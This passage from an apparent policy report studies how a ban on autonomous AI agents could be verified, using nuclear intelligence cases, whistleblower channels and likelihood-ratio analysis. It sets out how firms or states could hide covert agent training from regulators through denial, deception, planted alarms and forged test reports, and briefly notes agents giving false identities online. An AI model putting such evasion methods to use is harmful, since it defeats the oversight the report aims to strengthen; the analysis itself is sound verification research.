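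On October 9, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not say what information the three had shared.

Without that information, outsiders can't judge which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a serious concern. The three researchers also said they feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. If so, other employees may be less willing to speak up whichever account is right. Someone who isn't sure what they can safely tell an invited investigator will probably say less. SB 53 may not protect employees who talk to METR, because it covers reports to public authorities and within the company, and METR is a private nonprofit.

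This was OpenAI's second such dispute of the year. In January it fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that employees can almost never prove retaliation in such cases.

### Asking citizens to report violations

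Employment law can't protect someone whose own government runs the secret program. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had tried to keep fission research out of the journals in 1939, was considering that problem by 1946. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023) credits one of his essays from that year with the idea that citizens should help check whether their state obeys a disarmament treaty. In the late 1950s Lewis Bohn and Seymour Melman independently developed it into a plan for "inspection by the people." The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn included it in a proposed revision of the United Nations Charter.

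*Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993) revived the plan after the Cold War and gave it its current name. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American bomb project, thought technical inspection would be enough for a treaty that left each side some weapons, but not for one that abolished them, because even a few hidden bombs would matter. The abolition treaty would require each state to make reporting violations a legal right and duty. Scientists would also watch for colleagues who changed jobs or stopped publishing.

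Politicians have shown some interest. In 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said he would sign such an agreement at any time. During negotiations on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, supporters proposed a "Rotblat clause," but the states did not agree to it.

There is little evidence that people would report their own government. In a 1958 poll in six countries, at least half of respondents in each said they would report a secret attempt to make forbidden weapons. Overall, 84% of scientists and engineers were willing, compared with 69% of other people. But Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, points out that the question was about "someone" making weapons, so respondents may not have thought of their own government. All six countries were also democracies, and saying yes to a pollster carries no risk.

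Portnoy lists four conditions for such a system to work: people must be willing to report, have a safe way to do so, recognize a violation, and report to a body that can check the claim. Recognizing a violation would be especially hard with AI. Bansak (2012) imagined citizens helping to monitor a nuclear test ban with earthquake sensors in their phones, but phones can't detect agentic training inside a building. Neighbors might report a new substation or constant fan noise, which would help investigators find a building, but investigators would still need an insider to learn the purpose of the work there.

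### Asylum and safe channels

Under Szilard's plan, an informant could walk into an international office with his family, make a statement and receive asylum. Szilard also proposed a tax-free reward of $1 million. The accused government would pay it, and would get the money back if the report proved false. Scher likewise suggests guaranteeing asylum for whistleblowers on AI projects and their families. Vanunu's kidnapping shows why protection may have to continue after the informant leaves the country. Portnoy doubts that anyone could deliver a reward or guarantee safe travel if a hostile government opposed it.

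Protecting a report in transit may be easier than protecting the person who sends it. Early proposals included telephone offices for anonymous calls and a radio transmitter in every home. Portnoy preferred ordinary mail, because inspectors could test it by posting letters from different parts of the country. Missing letters or signs of tampering would be evidence of a violation. Inspectors could test an encrypted website in the same way. A state could still search phones or punish anyone it caught visiting the site, so a successful test would not show that people felt safe using it.

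Regular private interviews could protect informants better. If inspectors speak to every researcher at a site twice a year, the state can't tell from the meetings alone who revealed something.

Scher also proposes that organizations submit regular statements that they are doing no forbidden research, each signed by at least five employees from different divisions. The coding firm would then need five signers who were willing to lie or knew nothing about the agent. If only 40 people worked on the agent, the firm could easily find five employees who didn't know about it, so inspectors should probably choose who signs.

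### False, mistaken and malicious reports

Any system that makes reporting easy will also receive many wrong reports. Portnoy notes that the European Commission on Human Rights, which accepted complaints from individuals, had received more than 4,600 since 1953 and rejected about 95% of them without asking the accused government to respond. Only about 18 cases reached a higher body. Human rights complaints differ from tips about secret programs, but a body monitoring a ban on agents should still expect to spend most of its time on reports that uncover no violation.

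Many false reports would be honest mistakes. Suppose an engineer at a coding firm sees a model work through a 50-step task with nobody approving the steps. The firm could be secretly training an autonomous agent, or it could be running a permitted test to confirm that its licensed assistant stops when it should. An engineer who knows only one part of the project may not be able to tell which.

Other reports would be deliberately false. A competitor might want inspectors to disrupt the firm's work, and a dismissed employee might want revenge or a reward. An informant may also invent a story to gain asylum or influence policy, as an Iraqi defector did with his account of mobile weapons laboratories before the 2003 war. Rotblat warned that a government planning to break a treaty could flood the system with hoaxes to discredit it. This has become easier because AI systems can write thousands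 of plausible reports. They can also produce fake photographs and internal messages to support those reports, so photographs like Vanunu's would be less convincing today.

Rotblat would have ignored anonymous reports and punished deliberate lies. This would exclude many hoaxes, but also reports from many frightened witnesses, which is why Scher wants anonymous channels. The Securities and Exchange Commission compromises by letting informants report anonymously through a lawyer, but they must reveal their identity to the agency before it pays a reward.

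Investigators can also judge an anonymous report by whether it contains something they can check. A report that names a group of servers, the dates of a training run and the vendor that supplied the tasks can be compared with power records and invoices, while a bare claim that a firm is building an agent gives them little to check. Portnoy suggested sending reports to a rival state, which would compare them with its own intelligence before anyone confronted the accused government. That would filter out many false alarms, but it would make the informant's safety depend on an adversary and might reveal legitimate secrets to it. For an AI agreement, a small international team that received intelligence from several states might be safer, if those states were willing to share it.

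## How well intelligence services have judged secret weapons programs

Since the 1940s, intelligence agencies have judged nuclear weapons programs by combining pieces of evidence that mean little on their own, such as informants' reports, invoices and satellite images. The seven cases below are well documented, but they are not a random sample, because each became famous and outsiders eventually learned much of the truth from a test, an inspection, a confession or an invasion. They are therefore more useful for understanding how agencies make mistakes than for estimating how often they make them.

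| Case | Start | Early indicator | Recognition | What settled it | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | 1943, with a full effort from August 1945 | Shipments of pure calcium from a German factory, 1946 | September 1949 | Radioactive dust from the first test | Expected the bomb about four years too late |
| Iraq before 1991 | About 1982 | Orders for detonator parts, 1990 | Summer 1991 | A defector, then inspections after a lost war | Missed most of the program |
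| Iraq, 2002–03 | No active program | Aluminum tubes, 2001 | 2003–04 | A search of the country after the invasion | Affirmed a program that did not exist |
| Iran, Natanz | Enrichment work 1985, building about 2000 | Purchases abroad, 1990s | August 2002 | An exile group's announcement, then inspectors' visits | Inspectors missed years of enrichment work |
| Iran, Fordow | By 2006 | Tunneling near Qom | September 2009 (public) | Combined American, British and French intelligence | None serious |
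| Libya | Mid-1990s | Reports from inside a smuggling network, 2000 | Late 2003 | Centrifuge parts on a ship, then Libya's admission | Misjudged how well Libya could use its equipment |
| North Korea's enrichment | Late 1990s | Purchases abroad, by 2002 | November 2010 | North Korea showed the plant to American visitors | Wrong about timing, then surprised by the scale |

The detection lag, meaning the time from the start of an activity until an outside body recognizes it, depends heavily on what counts as the start. Outsiders discovered Natanz about two years after construction began, but 17 years after Iran started working on enrichment. A ban on agents would raise the same question, since a firm could run a few experiments years before it trained a working agent.

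### The Soviet bomb

American officials knew that the Soviet Union wanted an atomic bomb, but they expected it later than August 29, 1949, when the Soviets tested their first one. According to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, US agencies had given 1953 as the most probable year. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, predicted 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never build one.

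The estimates relied partly on an expected shortage of uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up much of the world's best ore, and expected this to hold Soviet scientists back. But the Soviets' poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium. Spies had also given them about 10,000 pages of technical material, including the design of the American plutonium bomb, which they copied.

On September 3, 1949, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected fresh radioactive dust, and laboratories soon traced it to a nuclear explosion. A CIA memorandum dated September 20 still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, apparently because the analysts who wrote it had not heard about the dust. In a later book, Houghton blames the poor estimates on scattered organization. As Jackson summarizes the argument in *Book Review Roundtable*, the wartime effort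 to track Germany's bomb project had worked well because Groves controlled all of it, and nobody had that role after the war.

### The Iraqi program that analysts missed

Iraq began secret work on enriching uranium after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. International inspectors visited regularly but checked the sites Iraq had declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that some of the secret work went on in buildings next to those sites.

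In November 1990, US agencies had not detected a formal, coordinated nuclear weapons program in Iraq, so they estimated that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq's program went "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization," according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) describes it as a billion-dollar program that the International Atomic Energy Agency had missed.

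Iraq's nuclear program was a surprise partly because it used calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned. Western experts considered them obsolete and were mostly watching for centrifuges. In 1991 a defector described the calutrons, and that June inspectors photographed trucks carrying them out of a military base while Iraqi guards fired into the air.

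Iraq's biological weapons took longer to uncover. UN inspectors found that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a food for bacteria, although its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Pressed about the missing material, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industry, defected to Jordan. Within weeks Iraq handed over boxes of documents from a chicken farm that it said was his, and admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents.

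Kamel also told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons after the war. American officials later cited his defection as proof that Iraq could deceive inspectors, but rarely mentioned this second claim, which turned out to be largely right.

### The Iraqi program that did not exist

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, had biological weapons and was producing chemical ones. After the invasion, searchers found no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear program since 1991, and no stockpiles of biological weapons. President George W. Bush's WMD Commission, led by former senator Charles Robb and Judge Laurence Silberman, examined how the agencies had reached their conclusions.

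The nuclear judgment relied mainly on high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but they had the same dimensions and material as those in a conventional rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story.

Almost all the information on mobile biological weapons laboratories came from an Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named "Curveball," who had made it up. German intelligence controlled access to him, and the US Defense Department, which passed on his reports, did not check whether he was reliable. CIA analysts trusted the reports partly because they fitted the analysts' existing beliefs. Doubts about him grew inside the CIA before the war, but nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used the story in a speech to the United Nations.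 The speech also drew on another informant, whom the Defense Department's intelligence agency had discredited almost a year earlier without ever recalling his report.

The President's daily briefings made weak evidence look stronger than it was. They included many short articles on the same subject, so the claims seemed increasingly well confirmed even when every article relied on the same source.

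The two errors about Iraq are connected. In 1990 analysts took a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had no coordinated program. After that proved wrong, they gradually came to take such a lack as a sign that Iraq was hiding one. The commission considered their starting assumption reasonable, given Iraq's history, but found that it had hardened until they were in effect demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons. They ended up treating even facts against the centrifuge theory as support for it.

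In a 1997 assessment, analysts estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that it had started, but six years had passed since the war, so they couldn't say whether it had.

British analysts made similar mistakes. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004, the Butler review) compared earlier assessments with the underlying intelligence and with what was learned later. It found a tendency to overreact to past errors, so that worst-case estimates lost their caveats and became the accepted view. According to RFE/RL (2004), some of the intelligence came from untried agents, and the government's public dossier left out warnings about the intelligence's limits. The Acronym Institute's summary adds that Britain relied too much on Iraqi dissidents and later withdrew some of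 their claims as unreliable.

The American commission mainly faulted the agencies for failing to tell policymakers how little evidence they had. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgments, and it did not rule on whether officials had exaggerated those judgments in public. It accepted that even excellent spying might not have revealed the truth, because only a handful of people around Saddam Hussein knew about some of his decisions to stop work and destroy stocks.

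### Iran, Libya and North Korea

In August 2002, an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. American agencies had probably identified the site already, but inspectors did not visit until February 2003. The inspectors later found that Iran had bought centrifuge designs abroad and tested machines with undeclared uranium. Building the plant in secret was less clearly a breach, because Iran's agreement then required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A similar gap in the European Union's rules could benefit a firm that keeps an agent in "research".

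The agencies did better with Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain near Qom. American, British and French agencies watched it for several years, and the three countries' leaders exposed it in September 2009, before it had enriched any uranium. Its size was especially revealing because it had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for about one bomb a year.

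Researchers outside government can now do some of this work. In 2020, Iran said a fire at Natanz had damaged an "industrial shed," but private analysts used overhead images to identify the building as a centrifuge workshop. Zegart (2023), in *Understanding Nuclear Threats*, uses the episode to argue that such analysts provide additional staff and different expertise, but warns that their mistakes can spread quickly and take up officials' time.

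Satellite images still have limits when nobody can go inside a site. The United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and a third site in June 2025. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity in Iran*, Rodgers found almost no repair work at these sites. But construction surged in 2026 at Pickaxe Mountain, a suspected nuclear site buried under granite near Natanz, according to OODA Loop's *‘Surge in construction’ at suspected Iranian nuclear site, analysts say*. Analysts can see the digging but can't tell whether there are centrifuges underneath.

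Libya bought most of its nuclear program from A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology through a network of companies. British and American agencies had informants in that network, and by 2000 they suspected that Libya was a customer. In October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to Italy. Libya, which had already approached Britain about a deal, gave up the program in December. The WMD Commission found that the agencies had correctly judged what Libya bought but were less accurate about what Libya could do with the equipment, much of which was still in boxes.

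Khan also supplied North Korea. In 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building an enrichment plant that could produce material for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. In 2007, after the Iraq failure, an intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies were only moderately confident that the program still existed. In November 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern hall with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. The agencies had been right about the program for at least eight years, but they had no proof until North Korea chose to reveal it.

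### Measured accuracy

Famous cases make intelligence agencies look worse than they are, because correct estimates don't lead to inquiries. The political scientist Alex Bollfrass used declassified files to compare how well American, British and German agencies tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. Writing for Good Authority, Bollfrass reports that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while agencies in continental Europe were wrong half the time. Bollfrass also reports that since the 1960s, agencies had underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they overestimated it, so the 2002 overestimate of Iraq's program was a rare exception.

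Bollfrass also found that agencies did worse with larger and more complex programs, and with countries that also produced nuclear energy. They also did worse when a country imported much of its equipment, although trade leaves records that agencies can search. Estimates were better where international inspections were strict, probably because inspectors make it harder to hide secret work even when they only check declared sites.

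In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) examined American predictions from 1957 to 1966 about which countries would seek nuclear weapons, and found that close to 80% of those specific enough to test were correct. The online appendix gives enough detail to separate missed programs from false alarms.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that a country would seek weapons | 14 of 32 | 43 of 51 |
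| Correct predictions that it would not | 7 of 11 | 92 of 105 |
| Share of actual weapons efforts predicted | 78% (14 of 18) | 77% (43 of 56) |
| False alarms among countries that did not seek weapons | 72% (18 of 25) | 8% (8 of 100) |

(The last two rows count assessments, and several of these can concern the same country.)

Nearly all the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Analysts had expected allies such as Italy and Canada to want the bomb, and stopped expecting it when those countries did not build one. They got no better at predicting which countries did build one. Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures.

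The 80% figure also slightly overstates the agencies' skill. From 1960 to 1966, an analyst who always predicted that a country would not seek weapons would have been right 64% of the time, because most did not. West Germany and Japan together account for a fifth of the predictions, and another 54 predictions were too vague to score. Most importantly, predicting that a country such as Japan would not want a bomb is a different task from finding a hidden building.

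According to Baker, seven states are known to have pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the treaty that forbade them. Under the original inspection system, which concentrated on declared sites, inspectors missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. They did catch North Korea in 1992, because it had separated more plutonium than it declared. Later agreements, called Additional Protocols, let inspectors visit undeclared sites. This stronger system has had no known major failures, but only one known weapons effort, Iran's, has really tested it. Inspectors still rely mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to identify suspected undeclared sites.

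### Programs that nobody found

All of these figures leave out any program that remains secret. The true detection rate is:

detection rate = programs found ÷ (programs found + programs never found)

The published record would look the same whether outsiders had found seven of seven secret programs (a detection rate of 100%) or seven of ten (70%). Leaving out undiscovered programs also makes detection lags look too short, because the lags for those programs are still growing.

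Baker gives two reasons to think that few successful nuclear weapons programs are missing from the historical record. First, states usually want others to know that they have the bomb, because a secret weapon can't deter anyone. Of the ten states that have acquired the bomb, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. Second, a new government may reveal a program that an earlier one hid, as South Africa's did in 1993 when it announced that the country had built six bombs and dismantled them.

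The first reason probably matters less for AI agents. A state might announce a powerful agent to impress its rivals, but the coding firm would gain more by using its agent quietly. Failed or abandoned programs are harder to count in both fields because they leave no weapon or product to announce.

### Washington and DeepSeek

In the nearest AI case, the program was not hidden. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned about as well as much more expensive American ones. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites a report that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggested that the intelligence agencies had not clearly warned them.

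The evidence was public. In February 2024 DeepSeek published a training method that scores each attempt against the average of its group, and it later used this method for R1. In November it released a preview of a reasoning model. A month later it published a long paper on V3, the model on which R1 was built, saying it had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips at a cost of about $5.6 million. Apparently few people in Washington connected these releases. What the agencies told officials remains secret, so officials may have been partly responsible for the failure.

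The papers were easy to dismiss because many people in Washington assumed that a Chinese company under export controls could not come close to the leading American models, much as Groves had assumed that the Soviets lacked the uranium. Some then overreacted. The $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run and left out earlier research, staff and the price of the chips, but they compared it with the whole budgets of American companies and concluded that chips no longer mattered much.

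DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours of extra training, less than 2% of the eight million unexplained chip-hours in the coding firm's accounts. R1's training concentrated on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, and training an agent for long projects would probably take more chip-hours. Still, once a strong base model exists, a large change in what it can do may need only a small amount of computing.

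### From nuclear plants to AI developers

Investigators of AI agents could easily repeat the error over the aluminum tubes. A regulator that suspects the coding firm might learn that it has bought 10,000 office tasks, which the firm says are for testing its assistant. If the regulator calls that a cover story and then takes a clean inspection as proof of good concealment, the firm cannot clear itself. Investigators could guard against this by writing down beforehand what they would expect to find if the firm were honest, such as test reports covering all 10,000 tasks and no matching training runs.

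The monitoring body would also need to trace every report to its origin, because three newsletters that describe the same secret project may all rely on one dismissed engineer. The aftermath of Curveball suggests that when a source turns out to be false, the body should recall every assessment that used that source.

Nuclear history is less helpful for deciding what to look for. Allison and Herzog explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) that monitors have concentrated on plutonium and enriched uranium because making them requires large plants or gives off detectable emissions. Final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory and is hard to observe. But every bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, so a state that hides the laboratory still has to hide the plant that makes the material.

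AI chips are the closest equivalent to highly enriched uranium, but an unexplained chip is far less alarming than an unexplained kilogram of uranium. Fordow's size indicated its purpose, while a data center of any size could be serving customers. Agentic training is therefore more like assembling a weapon than enriching uranium, since a firm can do it inside a publicly known building. It would also produce nothing like the radioactive dust that revealed the Soviet nuclear test in 1949.

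Bollfrass's finding about countries with nuclear energy is discouraging for detecting secret AI agents, because nearly every organization able to build one also has a legitimate AI business. In an example from AI Frontiers, a state buys many advanced chips for a national cloud service, and a rival mistakes the purchase for a race to build superintelligence. But intelligence agencies' better record in countries with strict inspections suggests that routine access to declared AI developers would help agencies find undeclared work too.

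Allison and Herzog also observe that detection has tended to improve in jumps after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's program led to the Additional Protocols, and the exposure of Khan's network led to closer tracking of trade and shipping. No comparable discovery has yet tested methods for finding hidden AI programs, so forecasters must rely on their own judgment. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios about advanced AI, estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before an agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group says in *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it still has "substantial uncertainty."

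## How deliberate concealment weakens each signal

An organization hiding an agent program would probably try to mislead anyone looking for it. James Bruce, a former CIA analyst, distinguishes denial, which prevents or weakens observation, from deception, which feeds analysts false, misleading or selectively true information so that they reach the wrong conclusion (*The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, 2020). For example, the organization could keep a purchase off the books (denial) or invent an innocent reason for it (deception).

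### Effects on the likelihood ratio

The strength of an indicator depends on its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if a covert program exists ÷ probability if none exists

A ratio of 8 means that the observation is eight times as probable with a covert program as without one. A ratio of 1 means that it is not evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means that it is evidence against a covert program.

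Suppose a regulator searches firms' accounts for large orders of long office tasks. The percentages here are invented.

| Situation | Covert programs with such orders | Honest firms with such orders | Ratio if the regulator finds orders | Ratio if it finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.22 |
| Denial by covert programs | 20% | 10% | 2 | 0.89 |
| False evidence planted against honest firms | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.33 |

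When covert programs hide their orders, a clean record is almost useless as evidence of innocence, because most covert programs have one too. The orders that the regulator does find are also weaker evidence of a covert program, since a larger share of them come from honest firms. Planted evidence mainly weakens positive findings.

A covert program can also fake reassuring evidence. If 90% of honest firms could produce convincing test reports for their tasks and only 10% of covert programs could, the reports would be a good reason to drop an investigation. If forgery let 80% of covert programs produce them, the reports would be nearly useless.

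A regulator can adjust its ratios if it knows about the concealment, but otherwise it will keep treating a clean record as good evidence of innocence. American analysts made a similar mistake with India.

### India's nuclear tests in 1998

In late 1995, US agencies detected preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in India's northwestern desert, although they weren't sure the prime minister had approved one (Burr, 2013). The American ambassador protested, and when Indian officials asked for his evidence, he showed them satellite images of vehicles and test equipment at the site (Clark, 2021, *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*). India suspended the preparations, but the images had shown it what American analysts looked for.

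In 1998, a new Indian government secretly resumed preparations for nuclear tests. Crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual place by dawn. Visiting scientists traveled under false names and dressed as soldiers. Even senior cabinet ministers didn't know about the plan, and Indian diplomats assured the United States that there would be no surprise tests. On May 11, India exploded three nuclear devices.

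Clark adds that India drew American satellites away from Pokhran by making a minor missile test more than a thousand miles away look important. This claim is doubtful, as Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review of the failure, told reporters he gave it little credence.

American analysts could have discovered the plan despite the concealment. The ruling party had openly promised to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal. Yet *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) reports that a CIA paper from April 13 barely discussed the subject and suggested that no change was imminent. India had come close to testing several times and pulled back, which may have led analysts to expect it to do so again. Satellite photographs taken six hours before the explosions showed clear preparations. But the agency responsible was processing pictures of India on a routine schedule, according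 to a Time article excerpted in the Federation of American Scientists' *May 1998 Intelligence News* (1998). Jeremiah blamed American failings and Indian secrecy about equally.

Jeremiah also thought that the 1995 protest had probably prevented a test. So showing India the images may have been worthwhile even though it helped India hide the next attempt. An AI regulator would face the same choice. If it accuses the coding firm, fairness may require it to show its evidence, and the firm will learn which traces gave it away. Researchers who publish their detection methods have a similar problem, because the people they hope to detect can read them and adapt, which could make the methods less effective.

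### Syria's disguised reactor

*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how American officials found the reactor, a process that took years.

1. In 2001, about when construction began, US agencies started receiving information about contacts between North Korean nuclear organizations and senior Syrian officials. They later dated the cooperation to about 1997.
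2. By 2003, they thought the contacts probably concerned nuclear work, but they didn't know what or where.
3. In 2005, they learned of a joint project in eastern Syria. Analysts searched satellite images of the region and found a large building near the Euphrates River.
4. In spring 2007, they obtained photographs of the inside, which showed a reactor.

The disguise worked well against satellites. Syria had added thin outer walls and a false roof, which hid the building's resemblance to a North Korean reactor. Analysts could see no large cooling system or power supply from above, and they didn't notice the building until its exterior was complete.

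Israel obtained photographs from a Syrian official's computer. *The Destruction of Al Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) reports that Israeli military intelligence asked the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, to help check its suspicions in mid-2006. In March 2007, Mossad agents entered the Vienna home of the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission and copied information from his computer, according to *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012). The computer held almost three dozen photographs, according to Oleson. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* reports that the Mossad's chief told the White House about the reactor in April.

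American officials wouldn't say how they got their own photographs. Analysts checked the photographs by matching the windows, doors and openings in them with those in satellite images. On September 6, 2007, Israel bombed the reactor before it had started operating. Syria then demolished the ruins to destroy the evidence, but the demolition briefly exposed the heavy concrete structures inside, which matched the photographs.

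Some of the program stayed hidden much longer. In 2008, American officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they hadn't found the other facilities such a program would need. They also couldn't say where the reactor's fuel would have come from. In August 2026, almost 19 years after the bombing, international inspectors visited the reactor site and a second location identified by the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). The inspectors concluded that Assad's government had also failed to declare a plant for making fuel and a site for storing it, ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports. They found about 73 tons of uranium metal, including 55 tons of fuel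 rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*.

### Why only one secret held

Syria had to hide a large new building for about six years. It also relied on North Korea, whose nuclear specialists American agencies were already watching. India used its own scientists at a well-known site, and its new government had to keep the secret for less than two months. India also knew which signs would give the work away. We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most.

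The coding firm's position is closer to India's. Its building is public, it already employs the engineers, and it only has to hide a change in their work. The position of a state that builds a secret data center for agents is closer to Syria's, especially if it needs foreign chips. Even then, satellite images might not reveal what the data center is for, since the purpose of Syria's reactor became clear only when someone obtained pictures of the inside.

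### What each signal depends on

A covert program controls some signals directly. It can hide others only if customers, suppliers or former colleagues keep quiet. A few signals depend on physical limits that secrecy can't remove.

| Signal | Depends on the target's own statements | Hiding it needs outsiders' silence | Rests on physical constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center buildings, cooling and power | No | Partly: builders and the utility know | Yes |
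| Chip purchases | No | Yes: makers, sellers and shippers know | Partly: the chips have to come from a factory |
| Declared use of chips | Yes | Only if the chips are rented | Partly: total hours and electricity are limited |
| Task purchases | No | Yes: vendors and contractors know | No |
| Job advertisements and publications | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Researchers dropping out of view | Partly: people describe their own jobs | Yes: colleagues notice | No |
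| Behavior of released products | Partly: the firm chooses what to release | No | No |
| Web and payment traces | Partly: agents can state a false identity | Yes: websites and banks keep records | No |
| Insider and public reports | No | Yes, and employees' silence too | No |

Physical evidence is the hardest to remove, but it reveals the least about purpose. A job advertisement can describe agentic training openly, but a firm can choose not to publish one. Vendors' records may be the best compromise because they describe the work and the buyer can't alter them, but a firm that makes its own training tasks creates no such records.

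### Secrecy at honest companies

Even companies with nothing to hide from a regulator keep secrets from competitors and spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with tents and turnstiles. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

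AI companies have good reasons to use locked rooms and background checks. Anthropic has told investors that people using false identities apply for its jobs, and that foreign states or competitors could put pressure on its staff. But a company hiding an agent program would want the same precautions, so these measures alone don't show whether such a program exists.

Secrecy therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. In the earlier example of companies that stop publishing about agentic training, the ratio is only about 1.1 (90% ÷ 80%). If the threat from spies grows, honest companies will become more secretive and the ratio will fall further.

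Ordinary security measures can also discourage whistleblowers, because a team looking for employees who pass secrets to a foreign state may discover one who is talking to a regulator.

A company's secrecy is more informative when we know whom it keeps out. A company that fears competitors has good reason to keep visitors away from its training logs, but less reason to refuse an inspector who must keep the logs confidential. Refusing an inspector still wouldn't prove secret development, because inspectors can leak too, and a foreign inspector might be a spy.

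### Exaggerated progress and planted alarms

Deception can also make a program look more advanced than it is. A startup might call a simple assistant an "autonomous agent" to attract investors, and a state might exaggerate its progress to deter a rival. According to AI Frontiers, states that fear sabotage can be expected to do the opposite, since they would have reason to spread false information that they are behind. Analysts should therefore ask what a speaker gains from a claim before giving it much weight.

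Planted alarms, such as hoax tips, use up inspectors' time even if the target is eventually cleared. Suppose inspectors can investigate 20 alarms a year and receive 20 genuine ones. If someone adds 80 fakes that inspectors can't tell apart from the genuine alarms, each genuine alarm has only a 20% chance of being investigated that year.

Analysts can also become too suspicious. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, believed that Soviet deception was everywhere. Bruce describes how that belief kept the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko under suspicion for a decade. The experience made CIA officers so hostile to theories of deception that they later resisted efforts to study real cases of it.

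When a government says it won't do something, Clark advises analysts to look for evidence of the opposite. A denial is a sensible reason to check, but it isn't evidence of guilt, since an honest firm would also deny hiding an agent.

### Traces of the concealment itself

Hiding a program can make it easier to find in other ways, because secrecy costs money, takes time and brings in more people, as Syria's demolition shows. In another case, Libya pretended that a fire had disabled its chemical weapons plant at Rabta, which still worked. American intelligence reports presented the story as true at first. In March 1990, an analyst trained to look for deception compared the evidence with several competing explanations and found that the Libyans had painted burn marks on the walls and burned tires to make smoke.

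These traces are useful only if somebody looks for them, and the search can take a long time. The Soviet Union disguised underground command bunkers near Moscow as research facilities. According to Bruce, US Air Force analysts exposed them in the early 1980s by checking ten years of satellite images against each other for anything unusual.

The extra cost of secrecy may be too small to notice. The 10,000 tasks in the earlier example would cost $34 million, including computing. If secrecy doubled that, the total would still be less than 0.4% of OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on research computing. The coding firm would find it much harder to afford, so the cost of secrecy might stop a small firm's program even if nobody detected it.

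Extra people and delays would raise the risk of a leak, but the risk might still be small. Suppose the secret project needs 40 people for one year if the firm does little to hide it, or 60 people for two years if it does more. At 100 times Grimes's lowest leak rate, the chance of exposure rises from 1.6% to 4.8%.

More intermediaries also mean more records, but honest companies use intermediaries too, for example when they rent chips. Chip smuggling depends heavily on intermediaries, yet Epoch AI assumes that most of it goes undetected.

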